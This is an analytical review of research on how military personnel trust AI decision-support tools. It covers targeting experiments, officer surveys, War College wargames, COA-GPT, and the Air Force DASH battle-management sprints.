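For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler built a replica of a real AI targeting system and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants assessed target intelligence that came from either the AI or human analysts. The researchers explained in their project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, that they wanted to know whether people would defer to the AI because it seemed objective, or prefer human assessments because the AI has limits and it is hard to hold anyone accountable for it.

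*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants approved strikes more readily on the word of human intelligence officers than on information from AI, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Giving participants more detailed information eliminated this difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

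Shereshevsky's account gives the direction of the preference but not its size, as does the abstract, which the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*. The abstract describes "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", but this doesn't mean the aversion itself was strong, because in samples of this size a difference of five or six percentage points can be statistically significant.

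"No automation bias" also means something different in the Israeli study than it would at West Point. Kahn and colleagues counted how often people adopted a wrong answer, whereas the Israeli study compared how people responded to human analysts and to software. If officers approved 90 percent of the bad strikes proposed by analysts and 85 percent of those proposed by software, the comparison would show a preference for humans, even though the officers had checked both very poorly.

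Preferring intelligence from humans isn't necessarily a fault, because a willingness to approve a strike doesn't show whether the strike was justified. Some participants may have felt that an attack likely to kill civilians should rest on the word of a person who can be held responsible for it. Disputed press accounts describe the opposite behaviour among Israeli operators, who reportedly approved targets from a system called Lavender within seconds, but in wartime conditions that an experiment can't reproduce.

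Reluctance to approve individual strikes may matter less than the number of targets proposed. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that identifies 100 legitimate targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. At that rate, the system would generate 18,250 targets a year, and officers could reject 99 percent of them and still approve more than the human-led process identifies.

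### What explanations change

The detailed information in the Israeli study is a form of explainable AI, which shows users what a recommendation is based on. According to the abstract that Schneier reprinted, these features reduced aversion and led participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. However, greater acceptance is an improvement only if participants accept the right recommendations.

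In a hypothetical case, a system makes 100 recommendations, 80 of which are right, and officers approve 60 of the 100 without being able to tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

| Explanations | Right recommendations approved (of 80) | Wrong recommendations approved (of 20) | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Reassure officers about everything | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Help officers tell right from wrong | 64 | 8 | 72 |

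Both reassuring and informative explanations make people more willing to approve strikes, but people approve twice as many wrong recommendations with reassuring explanations as with informative ones. To detect this difference, an experiment has to include wrong recommendations and count approvals of them separately, not just measure overall willingness to approve strikes.

A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that automation bias falls most when a system's design makes users examine its output critically and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

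An explanation also has to reach the commander, who usually hears only a summary. If people accept machine advice more readily when it comes with detail, a commander who hears little more than that the software recommends a target should be warier than the analyst who passed it on, which may be healthy. But if the briefing officer presents the target as the intelligence section's own finding, the commander may accept it as readily as the Israeli participants accepted human intelligence. The commander would then be accepting machine advice without the extra scrutiny, and without the detail that might justify omitting that scrutiny.

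### Deciding whether to shoot

Trainee officers in an Australian simulation seem to have largely disregarded the AI software. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. Each of the 81 trainees played a gunner who used a remotely controlled weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 video clips, each about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger produced a weapon, a camera or a phone. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, so the right decision was to shoot only the people with weapons.

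Some clips had text labels, some correct and some wrong, that imitated those of Athena AI, a commercial object-recognition system. The labels made no significant difference to the decisions of the first 54 trainees. The researchers suspected that the footage was so clear that nobody needed help, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27 trainees. The share of correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 percent, but the labels still had no statistically significant effect.

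The experiment had only 27 participants, so it could have missed a fairly large effect. In one blurred scenario, the researchers' model estimated the chance of correctly shooting a rifleman in military clothing at 87 percent with a wrong label and 70 percent with no label. If that difference is real, even a wrong label helped, perhaps by drawing attention to the object. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance and may well be due to chance, but it is too large to support a confident claim that labels have no effect.

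The trainees could have used help. With clear footage, the model's estimated probability of a correct decision was 94 percent when the person in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32 percent when the person held an unusually shaped camera. By that estimate, about two in three trainees would have shot someone holding a camera. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that participants tended to hesitate before pulling the trigger, which is hard to reconcile with this estimate. Trainees also remained confident when they were wrong, more so with blurred footage than with clear footage.

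Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues discuss possible reasons in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* People may trust their own eyes over second-hand information, particularly when the stakes are high. The briefing had also warned the trainees that labels could be wrong. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the AI after the first mistake they noticed, which was reasonable because half the labels in the clips were wrong.

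People may behave differently when they can't rely on what they see. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues had participants distinguish enemy combatants from civilians under uncertainty and reported the opposite problem, overtrust. A commander listening to a briefing usually hasn't seen the target, so the Australian results are better evidence about the analyst at the screen than about the commander.

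### Advice that is wrong half the time

In both the aircraft test and the Australian simulation, the machine was wrong about half the time. On a question with two possible answers, such advice is no better than guessing, and someone who ignored all of it would have trusted it exactly as much as it deserved. "Aversion" is an odd word for ignoring such advice, although participants had no way of knowing the error rate in advance.

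Ten rounds with an adviser that is often wrong are also unlikely to make cadets complacent, because complacency comes from seeing a system succeed repeatedly. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. The cadets' rate of 8.3 percent could therefore be lower than the rate among officers who have used a good system for a year.

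Researchers have a practical reason for using bad advice. If a system is right 95 percent of the time, a participant needs an average of 100 rounds to see five mistakes. The West Point survey had only ten rounds and took a median of 12 minutes in total, and few cadets would sit through 100 rounds for a small amount of course credit.

The test also differed from real work because the cadets committed to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas an analyst typically sees the machine's mark first. People who have already formed a view have a reason to defend it, so the aircraft test may overstate how independent officers would be at a targeting screen.

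### Advice from a familiar colleague

The adviser was a stranger in most of these experiments, but *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) studied something closer to a working relationship. For three months, 62 US military cadets took part in command-and-control exercises with an assistant who gathered intelligence, validated targets and analysed threats. The assistant was a person for 21 cadets and a humanoid robot for the other 41.

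The cadets then faced a hypothetical dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. After they had chosen, their assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, which meant accepting more civilian deaths. Ten of the 21 cadets with a human assistant changed their answer, as did 20 of the 41 with a robot. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed again, 16 of them back to their original answer.

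Statements by cadets that they had simply followed the assistant's advice never exceeded 8 percent of the written explanations. Most cadets gave moral reasons, such as the number of lives saved or the duty of soldiers to bear the risks of war. An adviser can evidently change people's decisions while leaving them believing that they reached those decisions through their own reasoning. This would make influence hard to detect in a headquarters, where a commander who asks an officer whether they just followed the software may get an honest but mistaken no.

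The study can't show whether the cadets' trust was calibrated, because the dilemma has no agreed right answer. The human group had 21 people, so the study could have detected only a large difference between advisers. Working together for three months also doesn't guarantee a bond, as one cadet could not remember who the human assistant was.

The Israeli personnel preferred human sources, while the two groups of American cadets barely distinguished between human and machine. High stakes alone do not seem to explain the difference. The Israelis' preference was strongest when collateral damage was high, but the cadets who faced a hypothetical dilemma involving enormous numbers of deaths showed no such preference. Those cadets may have become less wary after three months with a robot. It may also matter that the American cadets could form their own view first, whereas the Israelis had to rely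 on someone else's facts about a target, as commanders usually do.

### From one person to a chain of command

No experiment with military participants appears to have varied the rank of the person who relays AI advice, or how much the recipient trusts that person. In the university study, human advisers relayed AI schedules to students, but there were no ranks, and nobody's career depended on the outcome. In the four military studies, participants had no real superiors or subordinates and could reject advice with a click. But a captain who rejects a recommendation in a headquarters may also be contradicting the major who has just endorsed it.

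The experiments tested people one at a time, so they cannot show how independently officers in a headquarters check AI advice. That could matter more than anything the experiments have measured. If each officer missed 8.3 percent of a machine's mistakes, as the cadets did, two officers checking independently would let through about 0.7 percent. If the second simply relied on the first, they would let through 8.3 percent, or twelve times as many, whereas the difference between cadets and the public was only about twofold. Real headquarters presumably fall somewhere between full independence and full reliance.

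The samples also represent senior officers poorly. The West Point cadets were 22 or 23 years old on average and will begin their careers as lieutenants, so they may be a reasonable guide to the junior officers who use these systems directly. A division commander has decades of experience, much of it from before the systems existed. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with mid-career and late-career officers, non-commissioned officers and other branches of the armed forces.

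Kahn and colleagues also raise the possibility that senior officers cause the problem by writing standard procedures that tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. In that case the error is the senior officers', and an operator who follows the procedure isn't showing automation bias. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing this with team-based laboratory experiments. Some teams might be ordered to treat the system's recommendations as valid unless they could prove otherwise, while others used their own judgement. If the first group accepted many more of the system's mistakes, the cadets' good results would apply only to people whose superiors leave them free to disagree.

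Such an experiment could also vary who passes on the advice. A team might have an analyst who sees the machine's output, an officer who presents it and a commander who decides. Researchers could change the presenting officer's rank or past record, or hide from the commander that the advice came from a machine, and see at which stage each mistake was caught or missed.

The main difficulty is finding enough people. The 236 West Point cadets would make only 78 teams of three, 39 with the order and 39 without. If each team saw five wrong recommendations, each group would see 195 in total. At the cadets' rate of 8.3 percent, the teams without the order would adopt about 16 of them. If the order doubled that to 32, the effect would probably be clear, but an increase to 24 could easily be due to chance.

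## Surveys of what officers say about trusting AI and each other

Surveys have reached more senior officers than the experiments did, but they record what people say about trust, which may not match what they would do with an actual recommendation. The main surveys on trust in AI and those on trust in colleagues also had different respondents and were conducted years apart.

### How a conjoint experiment works

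In a conjoint experiment, respondents rate invented AI systems whose features vary at random. One system might be very precise, unregulated and used for strikes, and the next less precise, regulated and used to gather intelligence. This method is useful because most officers, if asked directly which features matter to them, would probably say that all of them do.

Because each feature is randomized separately, the very precise systems are on average no better regulated and no less lethal than the others. The difference in average rating between the very precise systems and the less precise ones therefore estimates how much precision itself adds. Statisticians call this difference the average marginal component effect. It averages over every combination of the other features, including some that would never occur, such as a communications relay that causes civilian casualties.

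### What war college officers preferred

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports a conjoint experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, whose students include many future generals and admirals. The experiment ran in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Nearly 100 officers, most aged 36 to 55, gave usable answers. Each rated nine systems, for a total of more than 800 ratings. In an earlier account of the survey, *Trust but verify* (2024), Lushenko calls the officers a convenience sample that does not represent the US military, or even the Army and Navy.

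The officers read about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology to fight an equally strong enemy. Nine features varied: the platform (ground, air or space), its purpose, its precision, its autonomy, the civilian casualties, the friendly troops saved, the contribution to the mission, the regulation, and which other country used the technology. Officers rated their trust from 1 to 5. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25.

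| Feature | Compared with | Change in trust (0 to 1) | Steps on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most civilian casualties | 0–2 casualties | −0.31 | −1.2 |
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 | +0.4 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 | +0.4 |
| Full autonomy | Control shared by human and machine | −0.09 | −0.4 |
| Intelligence collection | Strikes | +0.07 | +0.3 |
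| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 | +0.2 |

Civilian casualties had by far the largest effect, three times that of precision. But the size of each effect depends on the range that the researcher chose, so this ratio doesn't show how much more officers care about civilians. The casualty figures ran from almost none to very many, whereas even the least precise system was moderately precise. A system that was usually wrong might have lost as much trust as one that killed many civilians.

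Lushenko concludes that officers can be sceptical of working alongside AI, and some of their comments fit that description. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." But the average ratings are more trusting, and suggest that the officers are more selective than hostile. Fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59 (about 3.4 on the original scale), slightly above neutral, and even the systems with the most civilian casualties averaged 0.47, just below neutral.

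Officers trusted systems in which human and machine shared control more than systems that people operated manually. Full autonomy reduced trust further when the purpose was to carry out strikes. Software that makes recommendations and leaves the decision to an officer is closest to the arrangement they liked best, which is mildly encouraging for decision-support systems.

US regulation did almost as well as international regulation, which Lushenko emphasises (average ratings of 0.66 and 0.67, a difference that was not statistically significant). Having some outside oversight seems to matter more than who provides it. Lushenko suggests that political approval may help shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong. If so, some of the trust officers reported in a system may be confidence that they would not have to answer for it alone.

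Neither the platform nor the other country using the technology had a clear effect. Some officers said they felt less confident if China had adopted it too, though, and one pointed out that China might then have developed countermeasures.

A few of the findings are less certain. Lushenko counts a result as significant at the 10 percent level, and the design allows more than 20 comparisons, so about two would pass that test by chance even if no feature mattered. The findings that officers trust AI more for protection than for strikes, and that those who favour congressional approval trust AI more, could be such chance results, though the evidence on precision and autonomy is much stronger. The result on congressional approval is also only a correlation, because the officers already held their views on it before the survey.

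### From an imaginary weapon to advice in a headquarters

Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decision-making. But the scenario describes a "military technology" and does not mention advice, and the 2024 account of the same survey is about partnering with machines on the battlefield. Lushenko argues that senior officers probably apply similar criteria at every level of war, citing research by Miron and colleagues on senior British officers. That may be right, but a colonel could easily trust a precise drone and distrust a program that writes campaign plans.

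The officers also knew from the scenario how many civilians the technology had harmed and how much it had helped the mission, so those who gave low ratings may simply have been condemning a bad result. A commander deciding whether to accept a recommendation doesn't have this information.

The experiment's biggest limitation for a headquarters is that the officers read each system's precision on a screen and had no reason to doubt it. A commander usually learns it from a staff officer or a supplier, and has to decide whether to believe them. None of the nine features describes a colleague, so the experiment cannot show whether officers would trust a system more if a respected operations chief vouched for it.

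Lushenko discusses the influence of other people, which the experiment did not vary. People sometimes trust AI because they have watched others use it, and Lushenko expects social pressure to be powerful in the armed forces, where leaders set the culture. Officers could therefore be exaggerating their trust in a headquarters' software to please their commander.

### Cadets and serving soldiers

In November 2023, Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. They trusted the systems more than the war college officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate ones, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. Lushenko does not attribute these differences to misplaced optimism. He later wrote *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War*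 (2024) with the philosopher Rob Sparrow.

In a headquarters with the same divide, lieutenants might pass on detections that their colonel would consider too unreliable. However, the cadets differed from the war college officers in age, experience and much else, so the comparison can't show whether the cadets will become warier with experience or keep their present views.

The West Point cadets who took the aircraft test in 2025 also answered questions about their attitudes to AI. According to Defense One (2026), a defence news site, 87.7 percent of them saw strong beneficial uses for AI, compared with 72.5 percent of the public, and 79.5 percent called it exciting, compared with 61.6 percent. The cadets were about twice as likely as the public to worry about dangerous consequences, but much less likely to call AI sinister.

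Kahn and colleagues estimate that these enthusiastic cadets followed a machine's wrong advice less than half as often as young members of the public did. A chief of staff who tried to find careless checkers by asking who likes AI might therefore pick the wrong officers. But this difference between groups doesn't show that the keenest individual cadets were the most careful. The two groups were also surveyed three years apart, which complicates the comparison.

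Lushenko cites a 2017 article in which Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald found that the soldiers who coordinate air support with ground troops preferred manned aircraft to drones when troops were under fire. Drone operators contested the findings. If soldiers react to AI advice in a similar way, they will trust it less in battle than they say they do in peacetime.

Researchers can reduce this problem by questioning soldiers during or after an exercise. They can then compare what soldiers say about a system with what they have just done with it, which a survey about an imaginary war does not allow. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Short, Cady and colleagues, describes collecting measures of trust from more than 80 soldiers in settings that included table-top exercises, simulations and mock battles. The work is part of a Pentagon programme, begun in 2023, to develop ways of assuring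 that AI systems are trustworthy. But Short and colleagues studied AI-enabled weapons, whose results a soldier often sees within seconds, unlike those of a plan.

### What soldiers say about trusting one another

The US Army has run a recurring survey of its leaders, CASAL, since 2005. *2015 Center for Army Leadership Annual Survey of Army Leadership (CASAL)* (Riley, Cavanaugh and colleagues, 2016) reports the answers of 20,015 soldiers, from sergeants to colonels, collected between October and December 2015. The Center for Army Leadership reported on the Army's civilian leaders in *CASAL Survey of Army Leadership Civilian Findings 2016* (2017), and Moshier announced a round for late 2022 in *Center for Army Profession Annual Survey of Army Leadership*. The 2015 answers predate ChatGPT by seven years, so they describe trust between soldiers before generative AI reached their offices.

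| Subject of the question | Favourable answers, 2015 |
|---|---|
| Trust among members of the unit | 83% |
| Members can make decisions about their own duties | 76% |
| Members can learn from honest mistakes | 75% |
| Immediate superior applies the principles of mission command | 71–78%, depending on the principle |
| Senior leaders encourage different points of view | About two-thirds |
| The same, among sergeants and staff sergeants | 51% |
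| Immediate superior involves the respondent in decisions or planning | 56% |

Most soldiers seem to have thought well of their units. The low figure for sergeants and staff sergeants is the most worrying for AI advice, because the analyst who first sees a machine's output may well hold one of those ranks. Another 27 percent of them disagreed that senior leaders encouraged different views. An analyst who expects dissent to be unwelcome has less reason to dispute a detection. But the question was about opinions in general, and a colonel who dislikes debate might still want to be told that the AI has mistaken a lorry for a rocket launcher.

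Riley and colleagues also measured "collective felt trust", the belief that an organisation's leaders trust its members. Majors, colonels and senior sergeants reported it more often than junior leaders. A commander who asks only senior staff whether people feel free to object may therefore get an overly positive answer.

In the survey's written comments about workload, some respondents named micromanagement as a cause of stress, and others as a reason leaders fail to relieve stress. Riley and colleagues link it to a failure to empower or trust subordinates. The comments show that the problem exists but not how common it is, and the published findings give no percentage for it. About three-quarters of active-duty respondents were satisfied with the latitude they had in their work, which suggests that most did not feel constantly overruled.

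Among active-duty soldiers who reported at least moderate stress from their workload, 37 percent named poor guidance from senior leaders as a contributing factor. Poor guidance can also mean too little direction, so this figure is not a measure of intrusive interference.

The U.S. Army's *Survey suggests Army focus on improving leader development* reports that in the 2010 survey, about a quarter of leaders believed their unit held honest mistakes against people, and nearly a third saw a "zero-defect mentality", the expectation that nobody will ever get anything wrong. The 2015 answers look better, but the questions differed, so the figures don't establish an improvement.

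High trust inside a unit may also coexist with low trust between echelons. Ryan Orsini, a US Army officer, distinguishes unit trust from institutional trust in The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads*. Unit trust grows or shrinks through daily contact between leaders and their teams. Institutional trust is confidence that the Army will really let a unit use its initiative. The 83 percent figure concerns unit trust. A battalion's officers could trust one another completely and still expect the division to take over as soon as the division's software showed something different.

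### Why the two sets of answers cannot be combined

It is tempting to conclude that because soldiers mostly trust one another, they will also trust the AI advice that their colleagues bring them. The percentages cannot support this. Suppose that 60 percent of soldiers said they trusted AI advice, an invented figure, and that 83 percent reported favourable trust in their unit. Three very different armies would produce these same totals:

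| Soldiers who trust AI advice, out of every 100 | Trust in AI depends on trust in colleagues | The two are unrelated | AI replaces distrusted colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the 83 who trust their unit | 60 | 50 | 43 |
| Among the other 17 | 0 | 10 | 17 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If trust in AI depends on trust in colleagues, a commander who damages trust within the staff would probably also weaken trust in AI. If soldiers instead turn to AI because they distrust their colleagues, the same commander might drive officers towards it. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities only by surveying the same soldiers about both kinds of trust. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas measured trust in people and the choice of AI in the same individuals, but their participants were civilian students.

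The closest military attempt seems to be a study of the US Air and Space Forces. It concerned how "transformational leadership", a style in which leaders inspire people to pursue a shared purpose, affects followers' attitudes to AI. OODA Loop, a technology and security site, carried a call for participants, which contained no results. Even a clear finding would not show whether followers trust their leaders' decisions, because people can find a leader inspiring without trusting that leader's judgement about a target.

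A correlation between the two kinds of trust would also be hard to interpret. In the 2015 Army survey, ratings of a superior's competence correlated at 0.73 with trust in that superior, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Competent leaders surely earn trust, but the same soldier gave both answers in one sitting, and some people answer every question favourably. That habit alone could make trust in colleagues and trust in AI appear linked.

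Adding a tenth feature to Lushenko's experiment would avoid this problem. The scenario could randomly say that the system's recommendation comes through either an officer who has served with the respondent for a year or a stranger. About 800 ratings would give about 400 for each version. Lushenko detected a shift of 0.05 for mission contribution with about 270 ratings per version, so another 100 officers would probably be enough to detect an effect of that size. They would still be rating an imaginary colleague, and a year of shared service is hard to convey in one line of a questionnaire.

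## Wargames and staff exercises with AI planning tools

Wargames and staff exercises resemble a working headquarters more closely than surveys or one-person experiments do, because people have to plan alongside colleagues who can argue with them. But most organisers wanted to know how quickly software could produce plans and, sometimes, how many of those plans would work. They paid less attention to how a group handles a machine's advice.

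### Two games at the US Army War College

Wilcox and Metcalf's account of two exercises in July 2025 comes closest to describing a real staff. On 18 July, officers on a course for theatre army staffs played a game set in the Pacific. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers discouraged the team from using it at the outset because of what they had seen in an earlier experiment. The players asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed, which was still early in the game.

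Donovan's plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players adopted it and realised only thirty minutes into the game that it was flawed. Even then, one of them deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team made the necessary changes late and nearly lost.

Wilcox and Metcalf attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or proposal. The remark also suggests deference. The players had already found the flaw, and the machine's approval was poor evidence against it because the machine had written the plan. Few commanders would let a captain answer an objection to a plan by citing its author's approval.

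But officers can also anchor on a colleague's plan, and they can be reluctant to discard half an hour's work. Wilcox and Metcalf don't give the length of the game or the players' ranks, and they don't compare this team with one that had no software. If the senior officer present defended the plan, the others may have hesitated for reasons that had little to do with AI.

In the exercise on 1 July, newly trained Army strategists had to propose a US policy response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation, which suggests that groups don't always stick to the first answer they get from a model. However, the students never discussed Taiwan, and it didn't appear in the model's output. The lead facilitator noticed the omission and had seen other students leave Taiwan out since it became less prominent in the news.

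Wilcox and Metcalf take this as proof that language models cannot reason about things they have no precedent for, and they think no amount of prompting would help. The exercise doesn't support so strong a claim. The model's training data surely contained a great deal about Taiwan, and there is no mention of anyone asking it what the students had overlooked. The students missed Taiwan too, so the exercise doesn't reveal a weakness peculiar to machines. It does show that a model working from a group's own description of a problem may overlook the same things the group did, and that the group may then be reassured because the model didn't raise them.

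Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". GPT-4o was already more than a year old, and much stronger models have since replaced it. A current model would probably be less likely to fail to account for the resource limits. But its plan would still be the first one proposed, and players would have less reason to look for flaws.

### What a controlled version would need

To test for anchoring properly, researchers would need to give many teams the same flawed plan, such as one that requires more ships than the team has. They could randomly assign each team to receive it as a machine's plan, as a human planner's plan, or as a machine's plan that arrives only after the team has drafted its own. If teams took equally long to find the flaw whether they thought a machine or a person had written the plan, the problem would be early plans in general. If teams that drafted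 their own plan first found the flaw sooner, drafting first would be a simple remedy. Some teams should also receive a sound plan, so that researchers can tell careful teams from those that distrust every plan.

Observers would have to note who first raised the flaw, that person's rank and how the others replied. They would also need to record how much of the original plan survived, since a team can fix one problem without reconsidering the rest.

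Finding enough officers would again be hard. If half the teams in one group found the flaw within twenty minutes, compared with three-quarters in another, a study would need about 58 teams in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With three groups and five officers to a team, that is 870 officers, not counting the teams with sound plans. Researchers could use fewer officers if they timed each team to the minute, but one staff course would still be much too small.

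### COA-GPT

An early research system shows that a good score in a simulation can reveal little about commanders. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) describe a program they built around GPT-4 Turbo at the US Army's research laboratory. A user enters the mission, the terrain and the position of every unit, and the program proposes courses of action within seconds. The user can then ask for changes in plain English.

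Goecks and Waytowich tested the program in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. A force of 16 units had to cross a river by several bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. For each version of the program, they generated five plans and simulated each plan ten times. The game is mostly deterministic, so these 50 battles provide much less information than simulating 50 different plans would.

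The program's best version scored 3.4 percent below a human expert on average. That result is somewhat impressive because the expert could redirect units throughout the battle, while the program issued one set of orders at the start. But the program's plans led to more friendly losses than the other methods, including older AI systems, and the expert had the fewest losses and the most kills. Goecks and Waytowich think the program's inability to adjust its orders may explain its losses.

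No commander judged these plans during the comparison. The "human feedback" was two fixed instructions, the same for every plan. The second was to send only the scout to one bridge and split most of the other units into two groups heading for the enemy's artillery. Scores improved after the feedback, as expected given that it contained much of a plan. The test therefore shows that the program could follow good directions, but not whether a busy staff would provide them.

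In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, criticises the system's scoring and compares it to the body counts that Robert McNamara's Pentagon used to measure progress in Vietnam. The system earns 10 points for each unit that crosses a bridge and for each enemy unit destroyed, and loses 10 for each friendly unit lost or each retreat over a bridge. A tank unit that crosses a bridge, destroys one enemy unit and is then lost still earns a net 10 points. The scoring rules that Goecks and Waytowich list include no points for taking the objective.

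Gallitelli also objects that the simulation has no fog of war, because the program has everyone's location, and no friction, the accumulation of mishaps that makes simple things hard in battle. A plan could work perfectly in the simulation and fail in a real battle, while its score gives commanders a false sense of objectivity.

In Vietnam, units exaggerated enemy losses and understated their own to please their superiors. In a later study, only 2 percent of American commanders thought the body count was an effective measure. This matters for trust because a staff whose commander likes high-scoring plans could similarly adjust its assumptions about the enemy until the commander's favourite plan scored highest.

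These objections apply more to the scoring than to the plan generator, and a staff could keep one without the other. Gallitelli concedes that the program takes seconds to do what takes a staff hours or days, and that it could offer dozens of plans when a staff usually has time for two or three. Goecks and Waytowich call their own simulated enemy simplistic and want to replace it with one that has its own intentions.

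### The Air Force's trials with battle managers

The US Air Force has published more numbers on people working with planning software. In its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), companies spend two weeks building tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. ExecutiveGov reported that in the first sprint, in April 2025, battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. That order favours the software, because people tend to do better on a second attempt.

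The second sprint, in July 2025, dealt with choosing a weapon for an identified target. The third, that September, dealt with longer plans, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting ship. The main figures come from the Department of War's release *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), Major General Robert Claude's comments to a reporter for The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026), the Air Force's own account of the third sprint.

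| | DASH 2: choosing weapons | DASH 3: drafting plans |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | About 16 minutes, 3 options | About 19 minutes |
| Software | About 8 seconds, 10 options | Under a minute |
| Valid options, people | No figure, but "on par" with the software | 48% |
| Valid options, software | About 70% for one company | 97% for the best tool |

Claims about how much faster the software was than human staff in DASH 2 range from 16 to 400 times. Breaking Defense (2025) reported the figure of about 400, which matches Claude's figures for the time per option. For a whole set of options, the software was 120 times faster, taking eight seconds instead of 16 minutes. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put the gain at 16-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Even a 16-fold gain would be large if the options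 were good.

Claude warned that not all of the AI tools' recommendations were viable. One type of mistake was to propose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes produced inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. Ohlund projected that a single fix would have raised the validity of one company's recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

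Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, about 90 options per problem would be invalid. Nobody can check 300 options in a few minutes, so a battle manager has to rely on the software's ranking. The error rate among the top few options therefore matters most, but neither the Department of War nor DefenseScoop reports it.

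The most helpful AI suggestions may also be the hardest to check. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that the exercise made him think of satellites and ships where he would normally think of aircraft. He added that he didn't have the training to make full use of other services' equipment. Someone without that training can see that a suggestion is new but may be unable to tell whether it would work.

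In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund gave several reasons for caution about the wide gap in the third sprint's results, 97 percent against 48. The organisers had chosen unfamiliar problems and put the participants under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants had to absorb about 20 pages of documents beforehand and often forgot or misremembered them. The company with the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could process them. Drafting a course of action is also only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model, and none of the tools was ready for operational use.

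The comparison is also between the best of several tools and typical human performance. The best human crew presumably did better than 48 percent, and the average tool worse than 97 percent. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports whether the judges knew which plans came from software.

Henley gives the validity of machine-made plans and of human-made plans, but not of machine-made plans that people had reviewed, which is the more serious omission for a commander. Review could easily have made the plans worse. If the crews had replaced a random tenth of the best tool's plans with their own, validity would have fallen from 97 to about 92 percent. In a scenario that people understood better, their changes might have corrected the 3 percent that were invalid.

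First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who was sceptical at first, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and good starting points, which increased Nguyen's trust. Treating output as a rough draft is sensible, but people tend to anchor on a starting point, which is how the War College team went wrong. The difference may be that Nguyen could see what was missing. Ohlund's team watched for hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output, and observed none, but a plan without hallucinations can still omit essentials such as fuel.

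Later trials have added little on accuracy. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that a larger experiment in 2026 showed AI tools could significantly improve command and control. Henley says in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that a member of the Space Force led a mixed crew in the most recent sprint, and that software showed operators and companies measurements from each run as it happened. Henley gives no error rates. Ohlund now wants to give crews ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer, which is more realistic but will make it harder to define a valid plan.

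### Next Generation Command and Control in the field

The Army's trials of its new command system involve far more people but much less measurement of advice. They began in September 2025 with one observer, one gun and one round. By November, the 4th Infantry Division had three guns and a drone whose video went through target-recognition software. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, says in *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), the U.S. Army's transcript of a press call, that his team had spent a week training the software on "hulks", old vehicles used as targets. The software labelled a hulk as a tank, which generated a fire mission.

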